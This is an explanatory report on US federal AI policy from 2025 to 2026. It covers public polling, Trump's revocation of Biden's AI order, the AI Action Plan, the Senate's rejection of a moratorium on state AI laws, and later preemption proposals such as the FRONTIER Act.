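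Polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is a better check because the center doesn't campaign on AI. It surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Another 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said too much. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey on Biden's order offered similar choices, and the responses split 75%, 18% and 6%. The ten-point difference could come from the pollsters' methods as easily as from a change of opinion. Either way, most Americans wanted more regulation both before and after Trump repealed the order.

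This opinion doesn't seem to have decided many votes. Annenberg also asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. Still, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, so party loyalty already shaped opinions about who should handle AI, though less than on immigration or the economy.

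### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, in EO 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement, EO 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order set a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for doing so.

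Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so EO 14179 also set up a review. Three senior White House officials had to identify any action taken under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy of AI "dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions where those changes would take time. Almost any rule could count as an obstacle to "dominance", so the officials had to decide how much of the earlier work to keep.

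The clearest loss was the requirement that companies report on their largest models and the safety tests they ran on them. It ended with the order because the Commerce Department had not finished its regulation. After that, the government saw test results only if companies chose to share them.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a small office that the Commerce Department set up after Biden's executive order on AI, test their models before release. Under Trump, the department kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. The office continued to test models for national security risks.

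The government's rules for its own use of AI also survived in part. Trump had told the White House budget office to revise two Biden memos on the subject within 60 days, and the new versions came out in April 2025. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems and test those with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The new memos put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and cut back the material on discrimination.

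Biden signed a separate order on building AI data centers six days before he left office. It stayed in force until July 23, when Trump revoked it in his own order on the same subject, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

### The consultation

The White House asked the public for ideas in February. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments of up to 15 pages by March 15 on about twenty topics, including chips, energy, copyright and risk. The White House had already settled the general direction, since the request described Biden's order as a burden on innovation and the plan as a way to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

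On March 21 Mintz (2025) reported that 8,755 comments had arrived. NITRD, the federal research office that collected them, ultimately posted 10,068 responses, and in April the White House (2025) announced that it had published "over 10,000". The totals measure participation, so a one-line email from a novelist counts the same as a detailed proposal from Google.

OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect AI companies from differing state laws in return for the companies' voluntary cooperation on security. It also wanted a guarantee that training models on copyrighted work was legal, and Google made a similar request. More than 400 actors, musicians and other artists objected in a letter to the White House, arguing that two of the richest companies in the world could afford to pay for the work they used.

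Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It therefore asked the government to keep testing models for security risks, tighten controls on chip exports to China and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, went much further, calling for mandatory off switches and a moratorium on AI systems that people might be unable to control.

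### The AI Action Plan

The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline. It proposes more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, which is weaker than the legal protection OpenAI had asked for. The plan didn't mention copyright. At the launch, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from, but his remark didn't change copyright law, and the courts still had to decide the question.

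The plan's text was more favorable to Anthropic. It assigned the renamed testing office to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also proposed stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips end up. But about a week earlier, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China its H20, one of the chips Anthropic had wanted to restrict. Anthropic welcomed the plan but said it still wanted national rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, which the plan did not include.

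The plan included neither the off switches nor the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had wanted. But it included one of the main premises of people who worry about AI safety, that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced models work, and it proposed federal research on understanding and controlling those models. It also kept a measure Biden had pursued to guard against biological weapons, requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

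Civil society groups had more reason to be disappointed. About 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights organizations published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that week, arguing that the administration had let technology companies write the policy. Comparing the administration's plan with the submissions supports a milder version of that charge. The companies got much of what they asked for on energy and regulation, but not everything, and they disagreed among themselves about exports. The administration's priorities are clearest in its proposal to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guidance on AI risks. That proposal was closer to the platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" than to anything the leading AI companies had requested.

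The plan itself was not binding, but Trump signed three orders with it that did bind federal agencies, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out. One sped up permits for data centers and another promoted exports of American AI. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Companies could still sell other models to everyone else. But the administration, which had promised AI rooted in free speech, was now setting conditions on the output of models sold to the government, while leaving safety tests before release voluntary.

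## Why did Congress reject a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025?

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many Republicans, who controlled the chamber, wanted one national set of rules, but the moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. It also threatened state laws that other Republicans valued and put broadband money at risk. The White House has since tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation, and Congress is still debating preemption.

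### What the House passed

The moratorium was one clause of the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", a package of Republican tax, spending and immigration measures that the House passed 215–214 on May 22, 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the clause would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws.

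The term "automated decision systems" covered much more than chatbots, and arguably included ordinary credit scoring. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of federal preemption, quotes a definition that includes any process using statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a score that materially influences a human decision.

The moratorium would have let states keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, and laws that treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. States could also have charged reasonable fees on equal terms. Shortly before the vote, House Republicans added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

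The moratorium would almost certainly have made Colorado's 2024 AI Act unenforceable. The act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. These duties applied specifically to AI and carried no criminal penalties, so none of the moratorium's exceptions fit. Colorado could still have sued an employer under its ordinary discrimination laws, but the act was meant to make companies look for bias before anyone was harmed.

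Election deepfakes are a harder case. Montana lets a candidate sue over a deepfake distributed within 60 days of an election without disclosure that AI was used. Senator Maria Cantwell, then the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, counted this among the laws the moratorium would block. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* explained that the moratorium would block civil remedies but not criminal penalties. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and read it broadly. A court might have decided that Montana's law regulated political advertisers rather than AI systems. Under either reading, New Hampshire could still have prosecuted Steve Kramer over the fake Biden call, because it used criminal laws that apply to any caller.

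Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorized imitation, might have survived the moratorium. It covers any simulation of a voice, so the state could have argued that it treats AI like other technology. Senator Maria Cantwell thought courts could block the law anyway. Musicians in Nashville would have had to wait for a court to decide whether it still protected them.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid such trouble by writing laws that don't single out AI. For example, they suggested strengthening discrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems whether or not they used AI, so it might have blocked that law too. A law covering all lending decisions, automated or not, would have been safer.

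### Why the Senate used broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and they had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on taxes and spending, limits debate and requires only a simple majority.

The Byrd rule keeps senators from using reconciliation to pass policies unrelated to the budget. If a senator objects that a provision is "extraneous" and the chair agrees, keeping it takes 60 votes. The moratorium was vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests. One excludes provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue, and the other excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their real purpose. The House had placed the moratorium beside $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems, but blocking Colorado's law would not have changed what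 the government spent on computers. Supporters also argued that a single national market would raise tax revenue by helping the economy grow, but senators could make the same argument for almost any business law.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered a way around this on June 5. His version made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service to places that lack it. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that a rewritten version complied with the Byrd rule, on which she advises, according to Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation*.

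This solved the procedural problem but made the moratorium less effective and less popular. The condition in the rewritten version applied to $500 million in new funding, or $10 million per state if divided equally. California could have refused that amount and kept regulating the companies that the moratorium's supporters cared most about. States with large rural areas, many of them Republican, would have found the money harder to turn down. Cantwell also warned that the June 5 text could affect states' participation in the whole $42 billion BEAD program.

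### The arguments

Supporters of the moratorium mainly complained that companies would face conflicting state rules. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They pointed to proposals in New York and Illinois that would have required AI developers to file reports and undergo audits, and argued that the costs would hurt small companies most. But the New York bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so few start-ups would have had to comply.

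Counting the bills introduced also exaggerates the problem. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, about one in nine, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

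Frazier and Thierer also argued, in an article that IAPP quoted, that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States in its competition with China. That may justify limiting state rules for frontier developers, but it is a poor reason to block San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software or a state law that lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. Cantwell listed both kinds of law among those at risk. Later preemption proposals were narrower.

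At least one prominent Democrat supported the moratorium. Colorado Governor Jared Polis had signed his state's AI Act but backed a federal pause to give Congress time to write a law for all 50 states.

Opponents doubted that Congress would ever write federal rules to replace the state laws. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Kiowa County Press that the proposal stood out for "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace them. Frazier and Thierer replied that laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI. They added that Congress had limited state interference with the internet in the 1990s without creating a new regulator. One of their examples was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes without replacing them. That law cost states revenue, but blocking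 their safety rules may leave people unprotected. Another of their precedents, the deregulation of airlines in 1978, left federal safety rules in force.

Privacy law is a closer comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that states had passed privacy laws because Congress had not, and that recent federal privacy bills then failed because of disagreement over preemption. This history offers little support to either side. The growing patchwork of state privacy laws did not push Congress to act, but a moratorium might have made action on AI even less likely, since companies already free of state AI laws would have had less reason to accept a federal one.

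Many Republicans objected to the moratorium on states' rights grounds. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Critics argued that local officials are often the first to hear about harm from software used in schools, hiring or housing. The best reply is that California's market is so large that companies may follow its rules everywhere, leaving people in other states subject to laws they had no vote on. But the moratorium would have applied equally to Arkansas and Montana, which have no such influence.

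Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove the provision. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. She said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", PBS reported. Her lawsuit relied largely on general laws about negligence and defective products, which the moratorium would probably have left in place. But states would have had much more trouble enforcing new safety rules written for chatbots.

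### The deal and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium partly because of the ELVIS Act. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. It would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted part of the $500 million, as The Markup (2025) reported. It also exempted laws protecting children online and people's voices and likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

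Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30, during a long session of votes on the budget bill. She warned that the moratorium could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives, and said Congress should pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before blocking state laws. She then joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. Voting began at 4:09 a.m., and the Senate adopted the amendment fifteen minutes later, according to the floor log in the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

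The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them, and they already had two, Blackburn and Collins.

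Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued their states' AI laws and disliked the risk to internet grants. Those objections, along with Blackburn's concern for children and musicians, probably mattered more than any general wish to regulate AI. Blackburn did not oppose preemption itself. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, a federal AI bill she drafted later, combined protections for children and creators with a promise in its title to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

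House support for the moratorium was also weaker than the vote suggested. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said in June that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have voted no. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

The Senate's decision left California free to pass SB 53, but the administration kept looking for ways to restrain the states, including the AI Action Plan's proposal to direct federal money away from them. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill that Congress passes every year, which makes it attractive for proposals that might fail alone. Trump endorsed the effort on social media on November 18, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption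 of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress (Alvarez, 2025). Republican leaders could not get enough support, and the final defense bill did not include preemption.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after paying for broadband networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained. Trump was using the same program as Cruz to pressure states, but without a vote in Congress. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave state child safety laws alone, a concession to one of the objections that had defeated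 the moratorium.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions, and either threat can influence state legislators before a court rules.

Colorado may be an example. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged the state's AI Act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement focused mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the legislature, but Polis had supported a national pause on state AI laws a year earlier, so the state had its own reasons to scale back the law.

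The administration has tried two other routes. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out an agency's view, so a court would still have to decide whether it is right.

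### Preemption after the 2026 elections

The proposals in Congress have become much narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI and rules for their own purchases.

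Most of the laws that Cantwell defended in 2025 would therefore be safe, but states would have less room to regulate frontier models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats still considered the bill's preemption unacceptable. In October, Cantwell published a framework that called for constant oversight of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. Thierer responded that there would be no compromise on a national AI law unless she took preemption seriously.

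Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. If Congress required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state's 24-hour deadline would stand, but a 15-day deadline would be preempted. SB 53 has both, with the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life, so someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule. A floor would also leave companies with differing state rules, which they wanted preemption to end. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

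The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027. He thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted. Hashim thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign such a bill. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected the veto threat to favor lighter rules.
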